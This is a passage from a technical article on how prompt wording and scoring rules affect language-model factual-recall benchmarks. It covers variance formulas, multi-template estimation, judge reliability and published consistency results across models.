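Here μ is the average accuracy over all acceptable templates and facts, which is what the designer wants to know. fᵢ is how much easier or harder fact i is than average, wⱼ is how much template j raises or lowers accuracy on all facts, and dᵢⱼ is the remaining effect specific to fact i in template j. These last three terms average zero over the whole pool, and their standard deviations are s_f, s_w and s_wf.

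The mean over the whole table misses μ by the average of n fact effects, plus the average of k template effects, plus the average of nk peculiar effects. Averaging independent quantities divides their variance by how many there are, so:

variance of the mean ≈ s_w²/k + s_f²/n + s_wf²/(nk)

The template term doesn't depend on the number of facts, because a template that lowers accuracy by 5 points does so however many facts the test contains. If s_w is 5 points, the error is 5 points with one template, 5/√10 (about 1.6) points with ten, and 1 point with 25.

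Large tests with one template can therefore look far more precise than they are. For the 62,992 conflict prompts of Yu and colleagues, a standard error that treats the prompts as independent would be at most 0.2 percentage points, but it would not account for variation due to the choice of template.

The usual 95% confidence interval should contain the true value 95% of the time, but it does so less often as facts are added. For a test with accuracy around 50%, one template and an s_w of 5 points, the interval with 1,000 facts is about ±3 points and contains the true value only about 45% of the time. With 10,000 facts, it narrows to about ±1 point and contains the true value about 15% of the time.

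*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) found the same pattern in data from Chatbot Arena, where people vote on pairs of model responses. Messing used model judges to score the pairs, then checked how often the usual confidence intervals from a single judge and prompt contained the average over three judges and five prompts. Coverage was reasonable with 100 pairs but fell to 78% with 2,000. A model judge adds its own term to the variance, and *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) points out that only more judges reduce it.

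The template error can be smaller than 5 points. In Messing's MMLU test, accuracy ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3% over four prompts. Differences between prompts accounted for 2.7% of the variance of the mean and differences between questions for about 80%, so it made sense to add questions before adding prompts. Messing had left out a faulty fifth prompt, which didn't ask for a letter and so produced many cut-off answers. Including it and counting those answers as wrong would have raised the prompts' share from 2.7% to 70%.

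### Estimating the template error from a pilot

Because s_w varies so much, Messing recommends a small pilot in which every question appears in every prompt. The researcher estimates the variances from the pilot, enters them in the formula and tries different numbers of questions and prompts.

The standard deviation of the template accuracies is not quite s_w. Even if all templates were equally good overall, their accuracies would differ, because each is an average over a limited number of facts. This adds s_wf²/n to the variance between templates, so the correct estimate is:

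s_w² ≈ (standard deviation across templates)² − s_wf²/n

To estimate s_wf, we subtract its question's average and its template's average from each result, then add the overall mean. We square these residuals, sum the squares, divide by (n − 1)(k − 1) and take the square root.

In the five-question example, s_wf is about 44 points, so chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 44/√5, or 20 points, between the wordings. The observed standard deviation was 8.9 points, so the test gives no evidence that any wording is better than another overall, even though 60% of the questions had mixed results. With 100 questions per template, the number Mizrahi and colleagues used, the same s_wf would still produce a standard deviation of 4.4 points by chance.

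Comparing two models on the same prompts is easier than measuring either one alone, because a template that is equally hard for both doesn't affect the difference between them. But templates can also affect models differently, and this effect can be substantial. *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* (Polo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) tested 15 open models on MMLU and found no set of templates that suited all of them.

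### Shared templates and separate paraphrases

Many studies give each question its own paraphrases instead of sharing templates. Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, for example, had GPT-4o mini write five paraphrases for each of about 53,000 multiple-choice questions. In this design the third paraphrase of one question has no connection with the third paraphrase of another, so a spread between "wording 3" and "wording 4" would be meaningless. Each question also has its own wording errors, and the variance becomes:

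variance of the mean ≈ s_f²/n + (s_w² + s_wf²)/(nk)

Now every term shrinks as the number of questions grows. With 1,000 questions and one paraphrase each, an s_w of 5 points contributes an error of only 0.16 points. *Beyond the Singular* (2025) derives a formula with the same structure for a model that answers each question several times in the same wording.

The two designs can give opposite impressions of the same model. With shared templates, a wording change that affects all questions alike has its full effect on mean accuracy. When Mizrahi and colleagues asked Nous-Hermes for a word without a given letter, replacing the full stop at the end of the instruction with a colon raised its accuracy from 4% to 65%. With separate paraphrases, gains on some questions offset losses on others. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, mean accuracy was usually within 5 points of original accuracy.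 A researcher who looked only at that average would conclude that wording hardly matters, even though more than 40% of the questions in some tests had mixed results.

Averaging removes only errors that vary from question to question. If the paraphrases are generally longer or vaguer than the originals, that shared effect remains in the mean. Lunardi and colleagues found that paraphrasing lowered scores significantly but left the ranking of models fairly stable. Random wording errors are unlikely to cause a consistent drop across so many questions. The models may have had an advantage on the original wordings, perhaps from seeing them in training, or the paraphrases may have been slightly worse questions.

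LAMA, which has one template for each of its 41 relations, lies between the two designs. If each template has an independent error of 5 points, an equally weighted average over relations has an error of 5/√41, or 0.8 points, but the score for any single relation is still off by 5. Polo and colleagues saw something similar on MMLU, although they used the same 100 templates for all 57 subjects. The best and worst templates were typically about 10 points apart within a subject, but the differences were much smaller when averaged over subjects, since a template that did badly in one subject could do well in another.

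Designers should use shared templates to test whether a template-based probe suite would give the same result with other templates. Separate paraphrases are better for measuring how often a user's own phrasing would change the answer.

### Covering many wordings cheaply

Running 100 templates on 1,000 facts takes 100,000 prompts. Mizrahi and colleagues used far fewer prompts for OpenAI's models by giving each question a template drawn at random from the collection. The overall accuracy estimates the mean over all the templates. They repeated this 20 times for each task, but their tasks were small. With 1,000 facts, 100 templates and an s_w of 5 points, a single pass reduces the template error to about 0.5 points and takes only 1,000 prompts, the same number as testing one template. However, you can't tell from one pass which templates are bad or which facts are unstable.

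PromptEval, the method that Polo and colleagues introduced, estimates the accuracy of every template from a small share of the possible prompts. It borrows a model from educational testing, in which each template i has an ease θᵢ and each question j a difficulty βⱼ:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − βⱼ))

If a question has difficulty 0, a template with ease 0.5 gives a 62% chance of a right answer and one with ease −0.5 gives 38%. The procedure has three steps:

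1. Choose pairs of templates and questions at random, while keeping the number of tests roughly equal for every template and for every question.
2. Run those prompts and fit the θs and βs to the results. In the more elaborate versions, the computer predicts a template's ease from its text, so that similar templates inform each other's estimates.
3. Use the fitted model to predict the missing results, and combine them with the observed ones to get an accuracy for each template.

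On MMLU, this method accurately estimated the distribution of accuracy over 100 templates with about as much compute as two single-template runs. In most cases 200 prompts were enough to estimate the median, but estimating the best and worst templates' accuracy took more. The distribution is often more useful than the mean. Polo and colleagues suggest using the 5% quantile, the accuracy that 95% of templates reach or exceed, as a guide to what someone unfamiliar with prompting might get.

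In PromptEval's basic formula, a good template helps with every question. The formula has no term for a template that helps with some facts and hurts with others, which can change results on individual facts without changing the average. PromptEval is therefore suitable for estimating how template scores are distributed, but a researcher who wants to know which facts are unstable has to test the facts in several wordings.

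Newer methods help decide how many wordings to test. *ReliableEval* (Lior, Habba and colleagues, 2025) treats the score as a random quantity that depends on the wording, and estimates how many random rewordings a reliable result requires. *SafeLLM4SE* (2026), a proposed standard for software engineering research, recommends repeating runs of a fixed prompt until the estimate reaches a preset precision or the budget runs out. The same rule works for testing additional templates.

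### What to report

Published results seldom contain enough information to judge the effect of wording. Messing surveyed ten benchmarks and found none that separated the variance due to prompts from variance due to other sources. Mizrahi and colleagues note that the papers presenting LLaMA, PaLM, GPT-4 and Gemini didn't disclose the instruction templates used to produce their scores.

A report should print every wording or publish the full list separately, and explain who or what wrote the wordings and how the researchers checked that they were equivalent. It should give the number of questions and wordings, whether the questions shared templates, and the scoring rule. It should report accuracy on the original wording alongside mean accuracy, because the original wording may not be typical. In 72.5% of the cases that Mizrahi and colleagues tested on OpenAI's models, the benchmark's own instructions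 scored higher than the estimated average over paraphrases. If the questions shared templates, the report should also give the standard deviation and the lowest and highest scores. If each question was paraphrased separately, it should give the mixed-result rate and both flip rates.

A study should also state how many templates the researchers tried before choosing one. If template effects follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 points, the best of ten templates will score on average 7.7 points above the mean. Publishing only that score makes ordinary variation look like an improvement.

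Finally, a report should state what its confidence interval covers. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, distinguish accuracy on a fixed benchmark from accuracy on the wider range of questions it represents. The same distinction applies to wording. The term s_w²/k is needed in the interval only if the claim extends to any reasonable template, not just the listed ones. For a test with 1,000 facts, a complete statement might read: "Mean accuracy was 61% over 20 shared templates (standard deviation 5 points, range 51–69%). The 95% interval, 58–64%, allows for the choice of both facts and templates."

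## Telling a changed answer from a scoring error

Researchers compute spreads and mixed-result rates from a table of right and wrong answers, which can contain scoring errors. Suppose a model answers "Warsaw" to one wording of a question and "It's Warsaw, Poland" to another. If only exact matches count as right, the table shows a flip, although the answer hasn't changed. Researchers disagree about how much of the sensitivity in published results comes from such errors.

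### Large effects from small format changes

In their 2023 study *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar and colleagues changed only the layout of prompts, such as separators, spaces, capitals and the numbering of options. LLaMA-2-13B's accuracy on a single task differed by up to 76 points between equivalent formats. In one task, sorting short passages by type of stereotype, deleting the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised accuracy from 4.3% to 82.6%.

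The researchers used two scoring rules. Exact prefix matching checks whether the output starts with the expected answer, ignoring capitals and spacing. Probability ranking compares the log-likelihoods of the valid options and takes the highest as the model's answer. With ten formats per task, the median spread was 7.5 points under probability ranking and 12 to 28 points under prefix matching, depending on the model.

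Part of that difference came from outputs that matched none of the valid options. Under prefix matching, Sclar and colleagues found that accuracy correlated with the share of valid outputs, at 0.64 to 0.76 for the Llama 2 models and above 0.93 for the Falcon models. A bad format for Falcon was therefore mostly one that kept it from naming any option. Probability ranking can also go wrong, but it avoids this problem because it compares only valid options. A median spread of 7.5 points remained under probability ranking, so malformed outputs can't explain all of the difference.

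### The case against the scoring rules

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the reported sensitivity comes from how answers are scored. They tested four open models (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Ministral-8B) and three commercial ones (GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash) on six benchmarks, with 12 prompt templates for each. They compared conventional scoring with a model judge, a second language model that decides whether an answer means the same as the correct one. The judge, usually Gemini 2.0 Flash, was given the question, the correct answer and the tested model's output.

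The largest change was for Gemma-2 on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. With log-likelihood scoring, its accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. (The paper also gives a range of 17 points under the judge, which must be a slip, because 12 accuracies that far apart would have a standard deviation of at least 3.5 points.)

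With the worst template, log-likelihood scoring gave an accuracy of 25%, which is chance level, so it apparently detected no knowledge. This is probably because some templates asked for a full sentence, such as "I have chosen option B". If the scorer compares the probabilities of "A", "B", "C" and "D" when the model is about to write "I", the comparison may have little to do with the option the model would choose.

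However, this comparison changes both the scoring method and what is scored. Log-likelihood scoring uses the model's option probabilities, while the judge grades a generated answer. The result shows that Gemma-2's written answers were much steadier than its option probabilities, but it does not show that a rule marked correct written answers as wrong.

Two of the other benchmarks allow a cleaner comparison because both methods scored written answers. On NarrativeQA, which asks questions about stories, the conventional rule counted shared words, so "Fifty years" earned half credit when the correct answer was "50 years". The ranking of the models was more consistent across templates when the judge scored the answers. On MATH, which contains mathematics problems, the conventional rule simplified expressions and checked whether they were equal, and its results were about as stable as the judge's.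 A rule-based scorer can work well if it recognises equivalent answers.

To check whether newer models had simply become more robust, Hua and colleagues also tested the older Llama-2-7B-Chat. Using the judge reduced the standard deviation from 14.1 points to 1.8. Scoring therefore probably inflated some of the early findings too, although the test used 12 paraphrased templates instead of the small layout changes that Sclar and colleagues studied.

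### Rank correlation

Even if a template lowers every model's score, it may leave their order unchanged. Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two templates agree on the order of K models:

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ dₖ² / [K(K² − 1)]

Here dₖ is the difference between model k's rank under one template and its rank under the other. Identical orders give 1 and reversed orders give −1. With four models, swapping two neighbors gives Σ dₖ² = 2 and a correlation of 0.8. Hua and colleagues averaged the correlation over all 66 pairs of templates. The last column in this table comes from human labels of one model's answers to 50 questions per benchmark:

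| Benchmark | Rank correlation, conventional scoring | Rank correlation, model judge | Questions with the same correctness in all 12 templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 86% |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 80% |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 52% |
| NarrativeQA | 0.59 | 0.87 | 66% |
| MATH | 0.96 | 0.96 | 68% |
| SimpleQA | none | 0.81 | 88% |

Each row uses the same models for both correlations. For the first three benchmarks, these are the four open models. Hua and colleagues also report higher judge-based correlations for all seven models, at 0.95 on ARC-Challenge and 0.90 on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions. But adding models can raise the correlation without making any of them more stable. If the added models are clearly stronger than the rest, every template will rank them at the top. Swapping two neighbors also lowers the correlation less in a longer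 list, to 0.96 among seven models instead of 0.8 among four. With the same models in both correlations, the GPQA figure rose from 0.15 to 0.50, so the templates still disagreed a lot about the order.

### Stable averages with unstable answers

The human labels are the best evidence in the paper, and they support a weaker conclusion than the one Hua and colleagues draw. Three students judged all 600 answers for each benchmark, and a majority vote settled disagreements. The labels covered Gemma-2 on the three multiple-choice benchmarks and GPT-4.1 mini on the other three. Hua and colleagues take the results to mean that templates have "minimal impact" on correctness. But the result changed between templates for 27% of questions across all six benchmarks, and for 48% on GPQA.

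Gemma-2's results on ARC-Challenge show how both findings can be true. It answered seven of the 50 labeled questions correctly with some templates and incorrectly with others, but the gains and losses balanced out, so its accuracy under the judge hardly changed between templates.

Some of the mixed results could be labeling mistakes. If 1% of labels were wrong, independently of each other, 11% of perfectly stable questions would appear mixed over 12 templates. Mistakes are an unlikely explanation on ARC-Challenge, where the students agreed almost perfectly, with a kappa of 0.99 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement). On NarrativeQA their kappa was 0.69, so mistakes or ambiguous answers may account for many of the mixed results.

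SimpleQA looks the most relevant to factual recall, but its 88% is limited evidence that answers survive rewording, because its templates only added a sentence before the unchanged question, such as "Put your analytical lens on and dive into the inquiry below." The figure also includes questions that the model got wrong every time. Answers still flip under semantic grading in tests that reword the question itself.

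Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, reach a less optimistic conclusion, partly because they measure instability question by question. If pᵢ is the share of prompt variants in which a model gets question i right, and p̄ is the average of the pᵢ, they compute:

brittleness = average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) / [p̄(1 − p̄)]

This is the share of the variance in correctness that occurs within questions. In the earlier five-question example, it is 0.128/0.246, or 52%. Romanou and colleagues found that it reached about half for some models, and that a single type of change altered the ranking of models in 63% of cases.

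Most of the drop in scores came from typing errors, altered spacing and stray characters rather than from paraphrases. Averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks, the worst type of paraphrase lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by 0.4 points, while the worst word-level change lowered it by 6.5. The corresponding drops for GPT-5, which ran with minimal reasoning, were 5.7 and 9.3 points. The models had to answer with a letter, so malformed answers may account for some of these drops. The researchers also ran each prompt only once, and they note that their estimate includes any random variation between runs.

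### Familiar answer strings

Log-likelihood scoring depends on the wording of the answers as well as the question. To isolate this effect, Janeiro, Videau and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?*, trained English models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, then trained Spanish models of the same sizes on a machine translation of the English training text. They also trained a 1-billion-parameter model on the English text after translating it into Spanish and back. Because the content was the same, the models should have learned roughly the same facts.

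On ARC-Easy, an easier set of science questions, the smallest English model beat both its Spanish counterpart and the model trained on back-translated text by 2.3 points. When the English and Spanish models had to write their answers instead of ranking options, they scored nearly the same, at 33.1% and 33.2%.

The researchers attribute this to log-likelihood scoring rewarding familiar strings. In one question about ecological relationships, the correct option, "parasite-host", had a log probability of −4.2, lower than the −3.6 for "mutualism". But the right answer scored far higher, at −0.5, under its usual name, "parasitism".

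Their method, ParaEval, gives every option several phrasings and keeps the best score:

score of option i = maxⱼ log P(aᵢ⁽ʲ⁾ | q)

Here q is the question and aᵢ⁽ʲ⁾ is the jth phrasing of option i, including the original. In the main experiments, Claude wrote up to five alternatives per option. These are some of the resulting gaps, in percentage points:

| Models compared | Benchmark | Gap with original strings | Gap with best paraphrases |
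|---|---|---|---|
| English and Spanish, 1B | ARC-Easy | 2.3 | 0.3 |
| English and Spanish, 1B | MMLU | 2.7 | 0.5 |
| English and Spanish, 8B | MMLU | 3.4 | 0.4 |
| English and back-translated English, 1B | ARC-Easy | 2.3 | 0.1 |
| English and back-translated English, 1B | HellaSwag | 4.4 | −1.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B in English and Spanish | ARC-Challenge | 4.4 | 3.1 |
| LLaMA-3.1-70B in English and Spanish | ARC-Challenge | 7.3 | 6.3 |

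The evidence from the small models is fairly strong, although translation errors could have created some real differences in knowledge. The two large models did not learn from matched English and Spanish texts, so they may know more in English. Their remaining gaps could come from differences in knowledge, phrasing or both.

Janeiro and colleagues chose the maximum because they wanted to know whether a model knows a fact in any form. An average would reflect whether the model assigns high probability to every listed phrasing, so one clumsy paraphrase could lower the score of an otherwise likely answer. On ARC-Easy, averaging increased the gap between the smallest English and Spanish models to 4.8 points. Summing the phrasings' probabilities worked nearly as well as the maximum, with a gap of 0.6 points. The sum approximates the chance that the model would give the answer in one of the listed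 forms.

Taking the maximum can lower accuracy as well as raise it, because the wrong options get new phrasings too, whereas at-least-one accuracy can only rise as a researcher adds wordings. For the smallest English model on ARC-Easy, ParaEval turned 102 wrong answers into right ones and 149 right answers into wrong ones. In one of those 149 cases, the model had preferred "They slow down" to "They speed up", but slightly preferred "Their speed increases" to "Their speed decreases". Paraphrasing only the correct options would have been badly misleading, since it raised the same model's MMLU score from 33.3% to 62.5%, while paraphrasing every option raised it only to 34.0%.

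A paraphrase can also add information. In a question about identifying minerals, the option "Drag an edge of the mineral across a tile" became "Streak test". A model may associate minerals with the term "streak test" without knowing what the test involves, so the two options don't test quite the same knowledge. The researchers checked only 20 paraphrases per language by hand, and one of the English ones failed.

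For recall tests with short answers, the equivalent precaution is to list alternative names for every candidate answer, such as "the Netherlands" and "Holland". In a knowledge-conflict test, both the memorized answer and the in-context answer need such a list. If only one has it, the scoring favors that answer.

### What model judges get wrong

Model judges often agree closely with people. In tests by Hua and colleagues, the kappa between the judge and the human majority was 0.92 overall, but only 0.67 on NarrativeQA. Replacing the Gemini judge with GPT-4o mini hardly changed most results on ARC-Challenge. The exception was Gemini's own accuracy, which had a standard deviation of 2.0 points when Gemini was the judge and 0.5 when GPT-4o mini was, so using only the Gemini judge would have made the model seem four times as sensitive.

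Judges are much less reliable when the reference answer, which they should accept as correct, contradicts their stored knowledge. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced reference answers with false ones and asked 13 judges to grade answers against them. One question asked for Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*, and the reference was the actor Bing Russell instead of Shere Khan. The answer to grade also named Bing Russell, but the judge marked it incorrect because it relied on its stored knowledge instead of the reference.

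On SciQ, a set of science questions, GPT-4o's grading accuracy fell from 98.5% with the original references to 49.8% with randomly chosen false ones. Nearly all the errors were like the Mowgli one. GPT-4o accepted only 14% of the answers that matched a randomly chosen false reference, but 60.5% when the false references were more plausible.

Telling GPT-4o to rely solely on the reference reduced its accuracy loss on SciQ from 48.7 points to 34.1. Asking it to reason step by step increased the loss to 66.2. Lee and colleagues describe the problem as a fundamental limitation of current judges, but their results vary a lot by model. GPT-5 never lost more than 2.8 points in the main tests, so choosing a different judge can matter more than rewriting the instructions.

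This weakness is especially serious for knowledge-conflict tests, where the in-context answer is false by design. Suppose a model gives 30 memorised and 70 in-context answers to 100 conflict prompts. A judge that recognises all the memorised answers but only 60% of the in-context ones will count 30 memorised and 42 in-context answers. The memorisation rate among recognised answers then rises from 30% to 42%, although the model's behavior hasn't changed. For short answers such as "Warsaw" and "London", searching the output for both names is safer. A judge could also compare two names without seeing the question, which should make it less likely to reject "London" because London is not the capital of Poland. Lee and colleagues did not test this approach.

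The judge's instructions are themselves a prompt. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) compared two equivalent sets of instructions, one beginning "You are an impartial judge" and the other asking for a fair and unbiased evaluator. With 20 trials per question, the wording changed how often the verdicts flipped and, for several questions, the majority verdict. The test used only ten questions, so it doesn't show how common the problem is. At a minimum, a researcher should grade the outputs from every prompt wording with the same judge and instructions.

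### Rescoring the same outputs

A researcher can separate changed answers from scoring errors by saving the complete outputs and scoring them twice, once with a strict rule and once with a rule that accepts equivalent answers. These are five invented outputs for different wordings of a question about the capital of Poland:

| Output | Exact match | Lenient rule | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warsaw | Right | Right | Expected answer |
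| It's Warsaw, Poland. | Wrong | Right | Same answer in a sentence |
| Warszawa | Wrong | Right | Same answer in Polish |
| Kraków | Wrong | Wrong | Changed answer |
| Q: What is the capital of Spain? | Wrong | Malformed | No answer |

Only one wording changed the answer, and another produced no answer, but exact matching counts four wordings as failures and gives an accuracy of 20%.

The full procedure has four steps:

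1. Score the same outputs with both rules, and compute the standard deviation and the mixed-result rate under each. If the sensitivity largely disappears under the lenient rule, the strict rule probably caused it. Log-likelihood results need a separate comparison, because they involve no written output. Even then, the researcher should have the model write answers to at least some of the questions.

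2. Check a random sample by hand, without showing the checkers which wording produced each output. The sample should include cases where the rules agree, since both can be wrong. If 200 randomly chosen verdicts contain no errors, the true error rate is probably below 1.5%. Small error rates matter here. A judge that makes independent mistakes on 2% of answers will report mixed results for 22% of perfectly stable questions over 12 wordings.

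3. Count malformed answers, refusals and hedges separately for each wording, and keep them in the total. *PSF-Med* (2026), a study of medical models that answer yes-or-no questions about images, reports that its scoring rule could not interpret between 3.2% and 8.7% of responses, depending on the model. These included hedges such as "possibly". The researchers left them out of the flip rate, so a change from "yes" to "cannot determine" did not count as a flip, although a doctor would certainly notice it.

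4. If many answers are malformed, try a clearer format instruction, but treat it as a new condition and run every wording again. Molfese, Moroni and colleagues (2025), in *Right Answer, Wrong Score*, found that format constraints make answers easier to extract, while free-form writing helps models reason. An instruction that alters the answer format can therefore alter the answers as well.

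## How much wording changes the results of factual recall tests

Rewording factual questions changes many of a language model's answers, even when researchers score them carefully, but often has little effect on average accuracy. Scoring errors explain some of the changes in answers in published results.

### ParaRel and its revision

LAMA had one template per relation. In *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021) added equivalent templates to create ParaRel, which has 328 templates for 38 relations, with between two and 20 for each. For example, "Homeland originally aired on ___" and "Homeland premiered on ___" are two equivalent templates, both completed by the name of the TV network.

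The researchers measured agreement on the 31 relations that allow only one correct object per subject. For each fact, they checked every pair of templates to see whether the model gave the same answer to both, whether or not that answer was correct. The consistency score is the share of pairs that matched. The models chose only among the objects that occur in each relation, which made the task easier than picking from the whole vocabulary.

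| Model | Accuracy with LAMA's template | Consistency | Right with at least one template | Right with every template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 48.1% | 61.1% | 65.7% | 29.5% |
| RoBERTa-large | 43.2% | 56.3% | 60.1% | 22.5% |
| ALBERT-xxlarge | 41.7% | 52.1% | 58.8% | 23.8% |
| Always the most common object | 23.1% | 100% | 23.2% | 23.1% |

BERT-large got about 36% of the facts right with some templates and wrong with others. The baseline in the bottom row ignores the subject, so it is perfectly consistent. BERT-large gave matching answers to 48.1% of template pairs even on facts it never got right, compared with 65.2% on facts it got right at least once.

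Hagström, Saynova and colleagues (2023), in *The Effect of Scaling, Retrieval Augmentation and Form on the Factual Consistency*, found that some ParaRel questions had two listed answers, such as both Sony and Nintendo for the maker of the SNES-CD. They removed these duplicates and the whole official-language relation, which left 21,830 facts in 30 relations.

On the cleaned data, LLaMA's accuracy rose from 67% with 7 billion parameters to 75% with 65 billion, but its consistency rose only from 67% to 71%. Atlas, a model that retrieves 20 Wikipedia passages before answering, reached 74% consistency and 80% accuracy with only 330 million parameters. Without the passages, its consistency fell to 60% and its accuracy to 41%. Atlas was not trained to work without them, but T5-base, the model it was built from, scored about the same (59% and 39%), so the passages probably account for most of the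 gain. Retrieval may help users, but it doesn't help test memorised knowledge, because the model can read the answer in the passages.

Some of the inconsistency came from the test. Several templates produced odd English, such as "Anne Redpath died at Edinburgh". The possible birthplaces included both Glasgow and Scotland, so a model that named the city in one wording and the country in another counted as inconsistent, even though both answers could be true. These problems affected consistency in every model that Hagström and colleagues tested.

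### Tests for gaps in knowledge

Some tests try to identify the questions a model can't answer, usually so that it can decline them. Zhao, Köksal and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Know What LLMs Don't Know?*, compared six ways of doing this:

| Method | When it flags a gap |
|---|---|
| Token probability | The answer's probability is below a threshold |
| Stated confidence | The model gives a confidence score below a threshold |
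| Internal-state classifier | A trained classifier predicts that the model doesn't know |
| Self-reflection | The model judges its own answer to be wrong |
| More information | The model says it needs more information |
| None of the above | The model picks this extra option |

One study tested six models, with between 1 billion and 70 billion parameters, on 1,000 questions from MMLU and 1,000 from HellaSwag, which tests common sense about everyday situations. The researchers changed the prompts in ways that should not affect what a model knows, by inserting spaces, adding typing errors, shuffling the answer options or putting one worked example before the question.

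If R₁ and R₂ are the sets of questions flagged as gaps with the original and the changed prompt, their overlap is:

overlap = |R₁ ∩ R₂| / |R₁ ∪ R₂|

Zhao and colleagues computed the same overlap for the unflagged questions. Their main score is the harmonic mean of the two overlaps, which is low if either one is low.

On MMLU, the "more information" method scored 0.74 for Mistral-7B after the researchers inserted spaces, but 0.04 after they added a worked example. In the example, the answer to whether more information was needed was "No", and the model probably copied it. The verdict still matched for 79% of the questions, because most weren't flagged in either run. But only 2% of the questions flagged in at least one run were flagged in both, so the 79% alone overstates how well the runs agreed on gaps in the model's knowledge.

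Verdicts can also stay stable when the model's answers change. When the researchers added a worked example, token probability scored 0.97 for verdict stability on Mistral-7B. But among the questions that passed in both runs, the model gave the same answer only 68% of the time.

The methods also disagreed with each other. With Mistral-7B, "none of the above" and stated confidence agreed on only 7% of HellaSwag questions. Agreement that low probably means that one method flagged nearly every question and the other almost none, so it reflects how readily each method flags questions more than which questions are hard for the model. On MMLU, the same two methods agreed on 54% of questions. Larger models did not reliably improve consistency, and some methods were less consistent with the 70-billion-parameter Llama than with the 1- or 3-billion one.

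In *Benchmarking Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models*, Razavi, Soltangheis and colleagues (2025) collected 11,469 trivia questions, each with nine model-written variations. They then tried to predict which versions a model would answer correctly. On the TriviaQA questions, a trained BERT classifier predicted this correctly about 66% of the time, so it is hard to tell in advance which wordings will lead to a wrong answer.

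A careless variation can exaggerate a model's sensitivity to wording. In one example, the original question was "At which city do the Blue and White Niles meet?" and the variation asked "At which geographical location" they meet. Llama 3.1 answered "Sudan's confluence" instead of Khartoum, which counted as a failure even though the new question no longer asked for a city.

### Thirteen models on SimpleQA and TruthfulQA

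*Same Question, Different Answers*, published in July 2026, gives the most detailed results. It tested 13 models, from Qwen-3 0.6B to GPT-4.1, on four benchmarks, two of which (SimpleQA and TruthfulQA) test facts. The models used greedy decoding, so random sampling could not change their answers, and the paraphrases had passed automatic checks of their meaning.

On these two, mean accuracy over all wordings was never more than 3.9 points from accuracy on the original wording. Individual results moved much more. Across the four benchmarks, the original label differed from the majority label for up to 23% of questions, and up to 47% of paraphrase sets contained conflicting labels. These are the factual results for GPT-4.1 and a small model, LLaMA-3 8B:

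| Measure | GPT-4.1, SimpleQA | GPT-4.1, TruthfulQA | LLaMA-3 8B, SimpleQA | LLaMA-3 8B, TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original accuracy | 38.3% | 76.3% | 3.5% | 28.8% |
| Mean accuracy | 37.4% | 73.7% | 3.1% | 29.6% |
| Right in at least one wording | 49.2% | 85.7% | 6.9% | 51.0% |
| Right in every wording | 25.0% | 58.5% | 1.0% | 13.1% |
| Flip rate, right to wrong | 11.3% | 5.8% | 32.4% | 21.1% |
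| Flip rate, wrong to right | 7.2% | 13.5% | 0.5% | 8.5% |
| Mismatch rate, all three labels | 13.9% | 9.1% | 15.7% | 17.2% |
| Mismatch rate, right or not right | 8.8% | 7.6% | 1.6% | 12.1% |

The last row is calculated from the flip rates and the original accuracy. It leaves out switches between a wrong answer and no answer, which make up nearly all of LLaMA-3's mismatches on SimpleQA but only about a third of GPT-4.1's.

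GPT-4.1 answered 25.0% of the SimpleQA questions correctly in every wording, about two thirds of those it answered correctly in the original wording. For LLaMA-3 8B, that share was under a third. However, LLaMA-3 answered only 37 SimpleQA questions correctly in the original wording, so its 32.4% flip rate represents 12 questions.

The figure of 47% may be too low. For GPT-4.1 on SimpleQA, the summary table gives 30% of sets with conflicting labels, while the detailed results imply 39%. For Qwen-3 1.7B, the figures are 47% and 61%. The lower numbers probably leave out the original wording.

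Letting the Qwen-3 models reason before answering lowered the mismatch rate on TruthfulQA at all six model sizes, for example from 15.7% to 8.0% for the 8B model. On SimpleQA, which tests obscure facts, it raised the rate at four of the six sizes, including from 15.0% to 20.5% for the 32B model. The researchers conclude that reasoning improves consistency, but they base this on the average over all four benchmarks, which does not show this increase.

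The pattern was different in mathematics. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, all 13 models had a mean accuracy on paraphrases 3.3 to 6.4 points below their accuracy on the original wording, whereas on TruthfulQA five models scored higher and eight lower. Like the drop that Lunardi and colleagues found, the GSM8K drop is more likely to come from familiarity with the original problems or flawed paraphrases than from random wording effects. Individual results were steadier on GSM8K, at least in strong models, and GPT-4.1's mismatch rate was only 3.1%. Results from mathematics are therefore not a reliable way to predict how much wording will matter in a recall test.

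### Self-paraphrasing as a remedy

The same researchers tried to get more correct answers by having the model paraphrase the question itself. A single prompt told it to write several paraphrases, use them to understand the question better, and then give one final answer. They tested seven models on part of SimpleQA. These are four of the results, before and after:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Not attempted |
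|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 39.4% → 41.8% | 50.0% → 50.2% | 10.6% → 8.0% |
| GPT-4o | 20.9% → 18.4% | 25.5% → 18.9% | 53.6% → 62.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | 9.2% → 12.3% | 39.5% → 68.2% | 51.3% → 19.4% |
| Qwen-3 8B | 2.7% → 4.0% | 48.3% → 76.3% | 49.0% → 19.7% |

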